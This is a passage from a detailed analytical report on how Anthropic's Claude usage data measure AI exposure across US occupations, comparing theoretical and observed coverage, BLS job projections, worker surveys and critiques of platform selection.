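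Under this way of counting, the blue area is a true upper limit on coverage. The grants officer in the earlier example would have a theoretical score of 85%, the highest observed exposure the job could reach, instead of 62.5%.

### How much of the gap comes from the scoring

The study counts augmentative use, in which Claude assists a worker, at half weight. If workers used Claude for every feasible task but only as an assistant, the red area would therefore cover only half of the blue. In computer and mathematical occupations, where 94% of the work is theoretically feasible, coverage would be 47%.

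Claude may therefore be used in more than 33% of this group's work. Each covered task scores between 0.5 and 1, so the covered tasks take up between 33% and 66% of working time. If 60% of the use of each covered task were automated, for example, each would score 0.8 and together they would take up about 41% of the time (0.33 ÷ 0.8). The half weight could account for anywhere from 0 to 33 of the 61 points between 33% and 94%. The remaining 28 points or more must come from tasks with too little recorded use.

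Eloundou and colleagues gave tasks that need extra software a weight of one half in β because a company has to invest in that software before it can save any time. Augmentative use gets a half weight for a different reason, which is its smaller expected effect on jobs. Building the software can remove the reason for the first discount, but the second still applies because employees continue to work through the task with Claude. If the chart does count tasks that need extra software in full, it discounts only the red area, which makes the gap look wider.

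### Ratings based on evidence

Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rated the tasks again in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026). They argue that when a language model rates a task without evidence, its rating can only reflect its existing assumptions about AI. Such ratings are also unstable. More than 20% of a model's ratings changed when the researchers changed only the setting that controls how random its answers are.

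They therefore collected more than 34,000 news articles and 19,000 research abstracts. For each of the 18,796 pairs of occupation and task in a recent version of O*NET, a search system picked out relevant passages. Three openly available models then rated the task using these passages and survey data on working conditions in the occupation. The test was still whether AI could halve the time a task takes, but it now applied to a 2026 agent, which can carry out a series of steps using a web browser and ordinary office software.

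When ratings were based on evidence, changing the randomness setting altered fewer than 1.6% of them. Human and automated judges preferred the evidence-based rating in over 72% of cases where the ratings with and without evidence differed. These comparisons are weaker support than they appear because they used a curated selection of tasks. For that reason, Mouchel and colleagues do not treat such comparisons from the development stage as evidence in their later paper.

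The evidence-based ratings also correlated more strongly with observed exposure, by 3.5% to 9.2% depending on the model. Mouchel and colleagues take this as a sign that the ratings are more realistic. But when adoption is slow, ratings of what AI could do should differ from what people do with it, so agreement with current use is a doubtful test. Updating the rules and the model without adding evidence gave a more telling result. The ratings did not fall, and in some industries they rose, so the original raters were not optimistic about AI just because they were working in 2023.

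In the November paper, *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel and colleagues used a larger design, comparing ratings from seven models by six developers with and without the evidence. They also produced versions with the models weighted to match recorded Claude use as closely as possible. When rating with evidence, each model had to split a task into two to five parts and judge it by the part that takes the most time. An AI's ability to draft a report in seconds therefore makes little difference to the rating of a task that is mostly inspecting a building.

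The average task score was 0.35 in the 2023 ratings. In the new ratings it was 0.47 without evidence, 0.31 with evidence, and 0.26 with both evidence and the adjustment to Claude use. Almost all of the drop below the 2023 level came from tasks that need extra software or image processing, which made up 41.4% of tasks in 2023 but only 12% to 24% in the evidence-based ratings. Six of the seven models found more tasks that AI could speed up directly than GPT-4 had found in 2023. The new ratings were therefore higher for what current AI can do alone and much lower for what it could do with software that does not exist yet. Some movement between the categories is natural, because a 2026 agent can already do things for which a 2023 chatbot needed extra software.

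The number of workers counted as exposed depends heavily on the weight given to tasks in this category. The table gives the number of US workers, in millions, in occupations that score above 0.5.

| Weight for tasks that need extra software or image processing | 2023 ratings | 2026 ratings with evidence | 2026 ratings with evidence, adjusted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
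| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

The 2023 ratings give a far higher count of exposed workers than the new ones with a weight of 1, which the radar chart appears to use, and a lower count with a weight of 0. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle the right weight, because it expresses how much unrealized potential should count as exposure today. The choice reasonably depends on the purpose, since someone planning a ten-year training program has more reason to include software that hasn't been built yet than someone explaining this year's unemployment rate.

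After the adjustment to Claude use, the new theoretical ratings are lower than the old ones in 20 of the 22 occupational groups, but they remain above observed exposure in all 22. The exceptions, on the same half-weighted scale, are legal occupations, which rise from 0.49 to 0.60, and business and finance, which rises from 0.52 to 0.55. Within legal work, paralegals rise from 0.53 to 0.86, while court reporters fall from 0.96 to 0.21. Observed coverage of legal work is about 20%, so generous ratings from 2023 can't explain most of its gap.

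The new ratings may also be too low for some tasks. Among 1,288 tasks with enough Claude use to count, the evidence-based ratings classed 12.3% as not exposed, and the adjusted ones 23.6%. Most of the tasks classed as not exposed involve some drafting or documentation, but other work takes up most of the time, so Claude can be useful without halving the total. The raters were also fairly small models judging what larger ones can do, and no outside human raters validated their labels.

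Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that good ratings would require people who know the occupations. Anthropic came closer to this in April 2026, when it began surveying Claude users about what share of their own work AI could do entirely on its own. About 9,700 respondents could be linked to records of their Claude use, and their estimates were generally higher than their occupations' observed exposure but lower than the theoretical score. Doing a task entirely alone is a stricter test than halving the time it takes, which would explain some of the gap between the estimates and the theoretical score. The respondents were regular Claude users, who may have a higher opinion of AI than their colleagues do. People with at least 15 years of experience gave estimates about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year of work. Many respondents said that AI lacked the judgment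 and knowledge of context that their jobs require, which raters from outside an occupation could easily overlook.

### Whether the figures are already out of date

The objections so far imply that the blue area is too large. It may also be too small in places, because the ratings date from early 2023 and the usage data from August and November 2025, before the AI agents of 2026 were widely used. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 Economic Index report that most Claude use a year earlier was conversational, but that sessions increasingly consist of long tasks Claude carries out as an agent.

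This shift could raise coverage even if people used Claude for the same tasks. The median conversation that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, an Anthropic product for longer office tasks. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the median session that produces one has a single human prompt. The first kind of session would often count as augmentative and the second as automated, and automated use counts twice as much toward coverage. Anthropic rated Claude's autonomy on a scale from 1 to 5 and found it 0.37 points higher on average in Claude Code. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more of the same work, and the rest came from people using the products for different things.

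Anthropic is an example of how far AI use can go. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Massenkoff and McCrory, report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Few employers are like Anthropic, which builds the technology and has organized its work around it. Even there, people have trouble keeping up, since non-technical employees would need half of their working week to read everything their agents produce. The need for human checking, one of the reasons Massenkoff and McCrory gave for the gap, can become a bigger obstacle as agents do more.

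The two complaints about the ratings are compatible. The November re-rating suggests that the 2023 raters overestimated software that nobody had built and underestimated what a model would soon do by itself. The underestimates matter more for observed exposure, because the filter excludes tasks with a β of 0, while a β that is too high has no effect unless people use Claude for the task.

There is little later data on coverage. In January 2026, Anthropic reported a simpler measure, the share of jobs in which people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks. It was 36% in data from January 2025 and 49% when the researchers pooled all their reports. In the next report, with data up to February 2026, it was still about 49%, according to PPC Land. Claude use had apparently stopped spreading to many new tasks, at least for a few months. Observed exposure could still have risen over that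 period, because the simpler measure does not distinguish automated from augmentative use. The June report has no new coverage figures by occupational group, so it does not update the 33% for computer and mathematical occupations.

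## Which occupations and workers score highest and lowest

Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 74.5%, followed by customer service representatives and data entry keyers. A summary by the Turkish news site Harici, *Anthropic study finds AI adoption remains well below its technical potential*, lists the ten highest scores and the work behind each.

| Occupation | Observed exposure | Work that Claude is seen doing |
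|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 74.5% | Writing, updating and maintaining software |
| Customer service representatives | 70.1% | Dealing with customers and handling complaints |
| Data entry keyers | 67.1% | Reading source documents and entering the data |
| Medical records specialists | 66.7% | Compiling, summarizing and coding patient data |
| Market research analysts and marketing specialists | 64.8% | Preparing reports and putting complex findings into words |
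| Sales representatives, wholesale and manufacturing (except technical and scientific products) | 62.8% | Contacting customers to promote products and take orders |
| Financial and investment analysts | 57.2% | Analyzing financial information to guide investments |
| Software quality assurance analysts and testers | 51.9% | Modifying software to correct errors |
| Information security analysts | 48.6% | Assessing risks and testing data security |
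| Computer user support specialists | 46.8% | Answering questions about software and hardware |

CBS News published the same ranking but described exposure as the percentage of tasks that AI "could potentially speed up or help perform". That description is closer to the theoretical score, which is much higher for most office jobs.

A task scores 0.5 if people use Claude only as an assistant for it, so an occupation can't score above 50% without some automated use. Eight of the ten highest-scoring occupations are above 50%. Programmers score 74.5%, which would require about half of the use to be automated even if Claude were used for all of their tasks. Customer service representatives rank second partly because, as Massenkoff and McCrory note, their main tasks increasingly appear in API traffic, all of which the formula counts as automated.

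### How many people these jobs employ

The ten occupations differ greatly in size. *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* (2026), from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), projects a loss of 153,700 customer service jobs, or 5.5%, by 2034, which implies that there were about 2.8 million in 2024. The same calculation gives about 194,000 medical records specialists and 183,000 information security analysts. There are about 697,000 computer user support specialists, according to *Computer User Support Specialists* on workxyz, a site that republishes BLS data. AI Work Index, a similar site, lists 121,200 computer programmers in 2024.

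That number is so low because US statistics count most people who write software as software developers. Programmers write, modify and test code, usually to specifications from developers or others, while developers also design the software. There were 1,693,800 software developers in 2024, 14 times the number of programmers, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*. Developers are not among the ten most exposed occupations, so their score must be below 46.8%. A headline about "programmers" therefore doesn't cover most of the people readers will have in mind.

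People in other occupations probably account for most of the use behind the programmers' score, because Anthropic matches conversations by content and developers far outnumber programmers. The ranking also depends on who Claude's customers are, and weighting the records to match the US workforce would change it. Programmers and developers may be even harder to tell apart in the unemployment test, because Massenkoff and McCrory convert their scores to older occupation codes, based on the 1990 classification, to match them to the CPS.

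The most exposed group in that test is much broader than the top ten occupations. It includes a quarter of US workers, or more than 40 million people, while the five occupations whose sizes are given above employ about 4 million in total. AI Economic Index's *Which jobs are most exposed to AI?*, an unofficial tabulation of the released scores, puts only 35 of 756 occupations at 40% or more. Many workers in the group must therefore have jobs in which Claude covers well under half of the work.

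### What a score of zero means

About 30% of workers are in occupations that have zero coverage because their tasks appeared too rarely in Claude's records to reach the threshold. Massenkoff and McCrory name cooks, motorcycle mechanics, lifeguards, bartenders, dishwashers and dressing room attendants. Harici adds electricians and nurses, whom Massenkoff and McCrory do not mention.

AI may still be able to do some of the work in occupations that score zero. *How AI will reshape work* (Yanatma, 2026) gives theoretical scores of 16.9% for food preparation and serving and 18.4% for installation and repair. By the 2023 ratings, a language model could therefore speed up about a sixth of the work in kitchens and bars. For example, a cook might ask a chatbot to scale a recipe or plan a supply order. If few cooks do so, or if they use another company's product, their score stays at zero. Still, most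 of what these workers do is physical, so their scores would be low under any threshold.

BLS now uses the scores as one of five sources for its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026). Three of the sources are theoretical, and two are based on actual use of Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. For each source, BLS ranks occupations by the percentage of others that score strictly lower. It takes the median rank within each type, theoretical and usage-based, and sorts 831 occupations into four categories, from low to very high. Using ranks avoids uncertainty about how high the scores should be, but every occupation with zero coverage ties for last place in the Anthropic source, so the Copilot data must separate them. TechInformed reports that 206 occupations are in the very high category. BLS warns that a low category does not mean an occupation is "safe from future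 technological change", and that a high one does not mean its employment will fall.

### Who works in the two groups

Massenkoff and McCrory used CPS data from August to October 2022 to compare workers in the most exposed group with those in the zero-exposure group. These were the last three months before ChatGPT's release, so generative AI could hardly have changed who worked in these jobs. The remaining 45% of workers, whose occupations have some coverage but not enough to reach the top quarter, are in neither group. Harici gives most of the figures.

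| | Most exposed group | Zero-exposure group |
|---|---|---|
| Average hourly pay | $32.69 | $22.23 |
| Women | 54.4% | 38.8% |
| Graduate degree | 17.4% | 4.5% |
| Bachelor's degree as highest qualification | 37.1% | 13.3% |
| High school diploma or less | 20% | 52.1% |
| Average age | 42.9 | 41.0 |

Pay is 47% higher in the most exposed group than in the zero-exposure group. The share of white workers is 11 percentage points higher, and the share of Asian workers is nearly double. More than half of the most exposed workers have at least a bachelor's degree, compared with fewer than a fifth of workers with zero exposure. The two groups differ little in age.

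In *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*, Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns (2025) found a similar pattern by sex, race, education and income. Exposure was higher in well-paid jobs that require a lot of education, regardless of the worker's gender or race. Their analysis builds partly on earlier work by Anthropic, so it is not fully independent.

Pay varies widely within the most exposed group. The median computer programmer earned $98,670 in May 2024, according to BLS, while the median computer user support specialist earns about $60,000. If employers used AI mainly to replace support and clerical staff, the people who lost their jobs would have earned less than the group's average.

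### The link with official job projections

Massenkoff and McCrory also compared observed exposure with BLS's employment projections for 2024 to 2034. In a straight-line fit that gave more weight to larger occupations, each additional 10 percentage points of coverage was associated with 0.6 percentage points less projected growth over the decade. They found no such relationship when they used the theoretical ratings alone.

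For example, if two occupations had 100,000 workers each, one with 10% coverage and the other with 60%, the 50-point difference would correspond to 5 × 0.6 = 3 percentage points less growth for the second, based on the line. If BLS projected 4% growth for the first, it would grow to 104,000 jobs by 2034, while the second would grow to 101,000.

Projected growth for individual occupations is often far from the line. Information security analysts and computer user support specialists have almost the same coverage, 48.6% and 46.8%, so the line predicts nearly equal growth, about 0.1 percentage points lower for the analysts. But BLS projects that the number of analysts will rise by 28.5% and the number of support specialists will fall by 3.7%. It also projects 7.1% growth for medical records specialists, who rank fourth in observed exposure.

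AI can increase demand for an exposed job as well as reduce it. The BLS staff poster *Projecting AI Impacts on Employment* explains that code written with AI may be less secure, which should create work in software testing and data protection. The staff also expect computer jobs centered on design to grow more than those centered on production. This fits the projections of 15.8% growth for software developers and a 6% decline for programmers. Upjohn Institute's *Horrigan returns to BLS to present AI and future of work research* describes a different exposure measure, under which projected employment grows in every quartile of exposure.

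### Does the link validate the measure?

Massenkoff and McCrory consider the link "some validation" of their measure because BLS analysts derived the projections independently. However, the measure and the projections are not entirely separate. According to the poster, BLS staff used exposure scores, including those of Eloundou and colleagues, to decide which occupations to examine for effects of AI, and observed exposure uses the Eloundou ratings as a filter. This overlap is unlikely to explain the link by itself, since the ratings alone do not correlate with projected growth, and usage data seem to add information that the ratings lack.

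They may add extra weight to work that was already disappearing. In its newer projections, BLS expects the number of data entry keyers to fall by 26% from 2025 to 2035. TechInformed reports that the agency attributes this to AI, machine learning, mobile data capture and software that reads printed text. Some of these technologies are much older than ChatGPT. Any measure that gives routine computer work high scores would tend to match weak job projections, even if language models had no effect on employment.

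The projections are also forecasts, and their record is mixed. BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* compares the 2014 to 2024 projections with what happened. BLS correctly projected 86% of the time whether an occupational group would grow or shrink. The evaluation also tests the projections against a naive model in which every occupation keeps its share of total employment. Across detailed occupations, the errors in those shares added up to 19.6 for BLS and 21.1 for the naive model, an improvement of only 7%. BLS was closer for 475 occupations and the naive model for 345.

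BLS projections were more accurate than the naive model for the two occupational groups with the highest observed exposure. Their error was 1.44 points for office and administrative support, against 2.07 for the naive model, and 0.45 against 0.62 for computer and mathematical occupations. Total employment grew about twice as fast as BLS had projected, but an error that affected all occupations equally would not distort a comparison between them.

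A good record over that decade may not make the projections reliable for AI, because BLS assumes that technology will progress as it has in the past and adjusts for new technologies conservatively. BLS staff say its methods "are not designed for extremely rapid structural change". If AI displaced workers quickly, the projections would probably fail to predict it, so their agreement with observed exposure cannot show that the measure would detect rapid displacement.

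Customer service may already be an example. Using a separate BLS survey of employers, the Daily Herald reported that the occupation lost 130,180 jobs between May 2024 and May 2025. That 4.8% drop is nearly as large as the 5.5% decline BLS projected for the whole decade, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because the projections also include self-employed people. The drop alone does not show that AI caused it.

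### Do exposed workers worry more?

Massenkoff also compared the scores with workers' fears. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) analyzes open-ended responses from 80,508 Claude users. This survey is separate from Anthropic's monthly survey, which asks users how much of their work AI could do. Claude inferred each person's occupation from the responses and looked for statements that AI was already replacing their role or was likely to soon.

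The share of respondents who felt threatened rose by 1.3 percentage points for each additional 10 points of observed exposure. At that rate, the share among computer programmers would be nearly 10 points higher than in an occupation with zero exposure. People in the top quarter by exposure mentioned the worry three times as often as people in the bottom quarter. Early-career respondents were much more likely than senior ones to express concern, though Claude could infer career stage for only about half the sample.

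Worry was high among respondents whose work had become much faster with AI, but also among those whom AI had slowed down. Those slowed down included artists and writers who found AI too rigid for their own work and feared that its spread would leave them with fewer jobs.

Anthropic takes the link between exposure and worry as a sign that people are broadly aware of where AI is spreading. But the sample is a poor basis for conclusions about workers in general, because it includes only people with personal Claude accounts who chose to respond. It leaves out people who don't use Claude or who use it only through an employer's account. The survey also had no direct questions about occupation or job threat, so the results depend on what people happened to mention and whether Claude interpreted it correctly.

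The way Claude inferred occupations may also affect the result. Claude relied partly on the opening question, which asked what the person had last used a chatbot for. It could have classed someone who mentioned writing code as a software engineer, an occupation with fairly high exposure, whatever their actual job. If people who code with AI are also more worried about it, part of the correlation would reflect how they use Claude rather than their jobs. Anthropic recommends confirming the findings with structured surveys that ask about these subjects directly.

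## Whether Claude's users can stand in for the workforce

Massenkoff and McCrory score jobs across the US workforce using records from one company's product. Claude's users are not a random sample of workers, and most people who use AI at work have used other products. If those products attract workers from different occupations, or people use them for different work, some scores will be too high and others too low, a distortion economists call platform selection.

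### What usage logs can show

Logs record what people did with AI, while surveys depend on what people remember and choose to report. Logs are also detailed enough that Anthropic, in its January 2026 report, identified more than 3,000 different work tasks in Claude.ai conversations.

Surveys can't match this occupational detail. Bick and colleagues use the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64, which reached 13,920 employed people in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. That sample is large for a survey but small when divided among hundreds of occupations. When Yin and Ogut used two rounds from 2024, only 270 occupations had five or more respondents.

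A survey of workers also misses AI use that doesn't involve them. If an insurer's software sends every incoming complaint to Claude, no employee will report using AI, yet this may be the use that most threatens their jobs. API traffic includes such use, which may be one reason the sources disagree about clerical work. Bick and colleagues find that clerical workers use AI less than exposure scores predict. But office and administrative tasks make up 17.6% of Claude's API traffic and only 9.4% of use on Claude.ai, while office and administrative jobs are 11.8% of US jobs.

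Logs cover only people who use the product, so they can't show what share of workers use AI for a task. Researchers can estimate that share from a survey, because it also includes non-users.

### One product among many

404 Media objects that a study of AI's effects on the labor market should not extrapolate from the uses of "one single tool" to every other tool. It concedes that people may use Claude more than other products for conventional office work. This only partly helps the study, because data from a tool used mainly for office work will show little of AI's effect on, say, illustration.

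In the 2024 survey rounds that Yin and Ogut used, respondents could name several AI products. Of those who used AI at work, 73% used ChatGPT, 46% used Google's Gemini and 12% used Claude, about the same share as used Midjourney, an image generator. Bick and colleagues estimated that 33% of workers used AI for their jobs in August 2024, so only about 4% of all workers were using Claude at work. By May 2026 the share using any AI had risen to 45%, and Claude's share has probably changed too.

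Claude's users also tend to do better-paid work. Built In's *AI Probably Won't Take Your Job* reports an average wage of $47.90 an hour for Claude.ai users in February 2026, compared with $37.30 for workers overall. Many users are outside the United States. Steele and Cruz describe the August 2025 records as global, and Anthropic lists the United States, India, Japan, the UK and South Korea as the leading countries for Claude.ai use. Part of the score for an American occupation may therefore come from people doing similar work abroad.

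People use Claude and ChatGPT in many of the same ways, but data from either one alone would give a somewhat distorted picture of AI use at work. Steele and Cruz compared the two products across 41 broad work activities. Creative thinking, working with computers and documenting information ranked high for both. Making decisions and getting and interpreting information also ranked very high for ChatGPT, while advising and teaching ranked high for Claude.

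### How Claude's traffic compares with US jobs

In May 2026, Yin and Ogut, researchers at Northwestern University and the American Institutes for Research, published the most detailed critique of using Claude's users to stand in for the workforce. In data from February 2026, computer and mathematical work accounted for 32% of conversations on Claude.ai and 52% of API traffic, but only 3.4% of US jobs. Food preparation and serving accounted for 8.8% of jobs but 0.7% of Claude.ai conversations.

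These figures compare conversations with jobs, so they don't measure how users compare with workers. Anthropic matches conversations by content, so some of the 32% comes from accountants, scientists and students who asked for help with code.

Even a representative sample of workers would not produce conversations in proportion to employment. In the 2024 survey, about 55% of computer and mathematical workers had used AI at work, compared with about a third of all workers. They should therefore make up roughly 6% of the people who use AI at work (3.4% × 0.55 ÷ 0.33). The gap between 6% and 32% could come from heavier use by each programmer, coding by people in other jobs, or Claude's particular appeal to programmers. Only the last is platform selection, so comparing 32% with 3.4% overstates it, though nobody can say by how much without knowing who the users are.

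### What happens when the data change

Yin and Ogut then tested whether the choice of platform affects research on employment. They used 13.1 million observations from the American Community Survey, a large annual government survey, for 2015 to 2024. Using difference-in-differences, they estimated how employment changed after 2022 in more exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones. They repeated the calculation with ten exposure measures built from Claude or Copilot data and kept the rest of the method the same.

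When exposure was measured with Claude.ai data from December 2024, employment fell 0.12 percentage points more in occupations that were one standard deviation more exposed. With data from February 2026, the difference was 0.22 points. Both estimates used the same employment records, so the change must have come from the Claude data.

Among the eight measures that Yin and Ogut did not reweight to match the workforce, the largest estimate is 1.9 times the smallest. They give this ratio for all ten measures, but including the two reweighted ones raises it to about 22, mainly because the smallest estimate, 0.01 points, is almost zero. A formal test narrowly failed to reject the hypothesis that all ten measures share one true effect on employment.

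The two estimates behind the factor of 1.9 also come from raw shares of Claude conversations, which Massenkoff and McCrory don't use as exposure scores. Yin and Ogut also combined each release of Claude data with the theoretical ratings and time shares, which is closer to the study's method. Those estimates ranged only from 0.08 to 0.12 points, and they shrank in the later releases instead of growing. The choice of data still changes the estimate, but by less than a factor of 1.9.

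Changes in the products can also shift the data. Built In reports that between August 2025 and February 2026, computer and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% on the API, as programmers moved from one to the other. Because observed exposure counts all API traffic as automated, this move can raise a programming task's score even if the same people are doing the same work with Claude.

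### Reweighting to the workforce

Yin and Ogut correct for platform selection by dividing each occupation's share of conversations by its share of US jobs, then dividing the occupation's exposure score by that ratio.

| | Programmers | Office clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of jobs | 1% | 10% |
| Share of Claude conversations | 10% | 5% |
| Conversations relative to jobs | 10 | 0.5 |
| True exposure | 0.4 | 0.6 |
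| Score inflated or deflated by conversations | 10 × 0.4 = 4 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 |
| Score after reweighting | 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4 | 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6 |

Before reweighting, programmers rank first because they talk to Claude so much, even though the clerks' work is more exposed. Reweighting removes the effect of conversation volume and puts the clerks ahead.

Yin and Ogut report the same kind of reversal in real data. Before reweighting, statistical assistants, computer programmers and actuaries were among the most exposed occupations. Afterwards the top occupations were customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers. Statistical assistants fell by 340 places, and customer service representatives rose by 145.

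Yin and Ogut also applied the correction to the link between observed exposure and official job projections. Before reweighting, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure went with 0.70 percentage points less projected growth over the decade. This is essentially the study's own result of 0.6 points less growth for every 10 points of coverage, since a standard deviation is 12 or 13 points. After reweighting, the figure fell to 0.38. They conclude that 45% of the published link disappears when the occupational mix of Claude use is replaced with the workforce's.

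To illustrate the stakes, they imagine dividing a $10 billion retraining fund among occupations. Dividing it by share of Claude conversations would send $3.87 billion to occupations with above-median pay where more than 60% of workers have a bachelor's degree. They compare this with dividing the fund by employment, which ignores exposure to AI. The comparison is a good argument against using conversation shares, but it doesn't show how well dividing the fund by observed exposure would work.

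### Does the correction fit Anthropic's measure?

In observed exposure, use of Claude beyond the threshold of 100 adds nothing to an occupation's score, but the correction treats heavy use as if it multiplied the score. If Claude had automated 40% of the programmers' work and 60% of the clerks', and every such task had passed the threshold, their scores would already be 0.4 and 0.6. The correction would divide these by 10 and 0.5, giving 0.04 and 1.2. The clerks would then appear 30 times as exposed as the programmers, when they are actually 1.5 times as exposed.

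There are signs that this happened with the real scores. Yin and Ogut's baseline measure appears to be the scores Anthropic published, as it covers 756 occupations and has a maximum of 0.745, the same as the programmers' 74.5%. Those scores were not multiplied by conversation volume, so the reweighting had no such multiplication to undo. The drop from 0.70 to 0.38 is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much platform selection affects the published link. The published estimate is also imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval of about 0.35 to 1.05 includes the reweighted figure.

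However, the ranking Yin and Ogut describe can't be Anthropic's, because customer service representatives are already second in observed exposure and could not rise by 145 places. One of their charts of these movements starts from each occupation's share of conversations, which would explain the difference. Steele and Cruz rejected these shares as a measure of exposure because they vary so much between occupations. The occupation with the largest share has 14% of Claude queries, while the median occupation has less than 0.01%.

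Platform selection still affects observed exposure, mostly through the threshold of 100 uses. An occupation's tasks may fall below it if its workers mainly use ChatGPT. A suitable correction would adjust the number of uses before applying the threshold. Based on the Claude.ai shares, a computing task would then need about 950 uses, and a food preparation task would need only 8. This would remove some programming tasks from those counted as covered and add some food preparation tasks.

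Even that correction would go too far, because it would be right only if workers in every occupation used AI equally. In the 2024 survey, only about 10% of food preparation workers had ever used AI at work, compared with 55% in computing. Scaling up the few kitchen conversations to match the number of kitchen jobs would therefore overstate how much kitchen workers use AI.

The threshold limits distortion at the top of the ranking, because additional conversations can't make a task count for more once it has passed the threshold. But an occupation can still end up in the zero-exposure group because its workers prefer another product.

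### Why the signs differ

Yin and Ogut describe the employment estimates from their ten measures as "uniformly negative". When they used raw conversation shares, consumer and business data from Claude gave similar negative results, such as −0.163 for Claude.ai and −0.144 for the API in August 2025. The two kinds of data gave opposite signs only when Yin and Ogut combined each separately with the theoretical ratings.

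The table shows those separate estimates as the percentage-point change in employment for each standard deviation of exposure. The last two columns leave out 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic disrupted employment.

| Claude data from | Claude.ai, all years | API, all years | Claude.ai, without 2020–21 | API, without 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | −0.087 | +0.015 | +0.006 | −0.042 |
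| November 2025 | −0.098 | +0.041 | +0.048 | −0.047 |
| February 2026 | −0.076 | +0.055 | +0.069 | +0.025 |

None of the API estimates differs significantly from zero, so the business data don't show that exposed occupations gained jobs. Without the pandemic years, the signs swap in the first two rows and agree in the third, and none of the six estimates is significant. Yin and Ogut treat the reversal as strong evidence that the user base drives the results, since both channels use the same models and the same method of matching conversations to tasks. But the reversal is weak evidence because it depends on which years are included.

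The same problem affects their largest figure, a 93% reduction. With all years included, reweighting cuts the employment estimate for the study's measure from −0.139 to −0.010. Without 2020 and 2021, the estimate is already near zero before reweighting, at −0.003, and is −0.020 after it. The pandemic hit the less exposed occupations hardest, so including those years in the "before" period makes employment in exposed occupations appear to fall later relative to the others, which were recovering.

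Leaving out the pandemic years does not make any particular exposure measure reliable. The estimates still differ from one measure to another, and the February 2026 Claude.ai shares still give a significant fall of 0.16 points. Yin and Ogut are right that researchers should try several sources of usage data before relying on one. Their figures of 45% and 93% are much weaker evidence, because neither measures how much selection distorts Anthropic's scores.

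### What workers say they use AI for

Bick and colleagues make a different criticism of usage logs, that Anthropic could assign users' conversations to the wrong occupations even if Claude's users were a perfect sample of the workforce.

The researchers avoided this in their survey by asking workers for their occupation first. They then showed each worker the ten most important activities for that occupation in O*NET and asked which ones the worker did and which of those they regularly used AI for. This gave an adoption rate, the share of people doing an activity who use AI for it. The researchers compared the survey answers with logs from Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot. No two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4, so the logs differed from one another as well as from the survey.

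Much of the disagreement seems to come from how the logs' classifiers label general activities. They assigned more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations to the task "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists it. When a lawyer drafting a legal document asks a chatbot to tighten a paragraph, the conversation may show only editing. The ten most common tasks made up 46% to 61% of use in the logs and 22% in the survey.

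Bick and colleagues name the Anthropic study among those that use conversation data as a stand-in for exposure, and consider such measures "likely inaccurate". As with reweighting, the effect of any error depends on the threshold of 100 uses. If the classifier assigns far too many conversations to a general editing task, it doesn't matter much for that task, which would pass the threshold anyway. But the specialized tasks that should have received those conversations may fall below the threshold and score zero. This could partly explain why observed coverage of legal work is only about 20%.

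The survey also shows that some workers in an occupation use AI while others don't, a difference that a single exposure score for the occupation doesn't capture. In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers use AI, but only one occupation in six exceeds 70%, and no task does.

When Yin and Ogut put AI use from the 2024 survey into the job projections test, the link reversed. Projected growth was 1.67 percentage points higher for each standard deviation of AI use, but 0.70 points lower for each standard deviation of observed exposure. Both measures could still be right. In the survey, AI use is highest among managers and business and computing professionals, many of whom use AI as an assistant. Observed exposure gives extra weight to automation, including API traffic for customer service and data entry, where official forecasters expect job losses.

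The survey has its own weaknesses. It draws on a commercial panel of people paid to answer questions, though Bick and colleagues weight the answers to match the workforce and find that the results agree well with government data on employment and earnings. It can also miss AI built into other software if workers don't realize they are using it. The survey is clearly the better source for measuring how many workers use AI, while logs are better for finding work that businesses have handed over to AI completely.

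### What Copilot data show

The closest comparison from another company is Microsoft's Copilot measure, which BLS also uses in its exposure categories. According to Yin and Ogut, Microsoft's researchers used about 200,000 conversations with the Copilot chatbot from September 2024 to score each occupation from 0 to 1 on how applicable AI is to its work.

Computing also ranks first in the Copilot scores, at 0.295, but sales is close behind at 0.292, followed by office and administrative work at 0.262. Healthcare support has the lowest score, 0.047. Food preparation scores 0.169, higher than management at 0.135, even though food preparation workers rarely report using AI. Its score may include conversations about recipes or restaurants with home cooks and customers.

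The Copilot scores also link AI use to weaker official job forecasts, which supports the study and suggests the link isn't peculiar to Claude. A one-standard-deviation increase in the Copilot score went with 1.50 percentage points less projected growth, more than twice the figure for observed exposure. ChatGPT data gave the opposite result, 1.74 points more growth, but the public figures divide workers into only five broad groups, so the result may reflect little more than the faster projected growth of professional jobs.

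The two companies' data differ more on individual occupations. Yin and Ogut compared the study's most exposed group with the group that Copilot data would select, and found that 28% of the occupations in at least one group were in both. If the groups are the same size, each shares about 44% of its occupations with the other. A quarter of all occupations chosen at random would include about 25% of the study's group.

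Claude's own conversation shares overlapped even less, at 0.19, or about 32% in common. Since these came from the same company's product, a different platform can't explain the low figure. The main cause must be the use of raw shares instead of the study's formula, though changes in Claude use between releases may also contribute. Microsoft's formula also differs from the study's, which presumably explains part of the disagreement with Copilot.

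### Adding other companies' data

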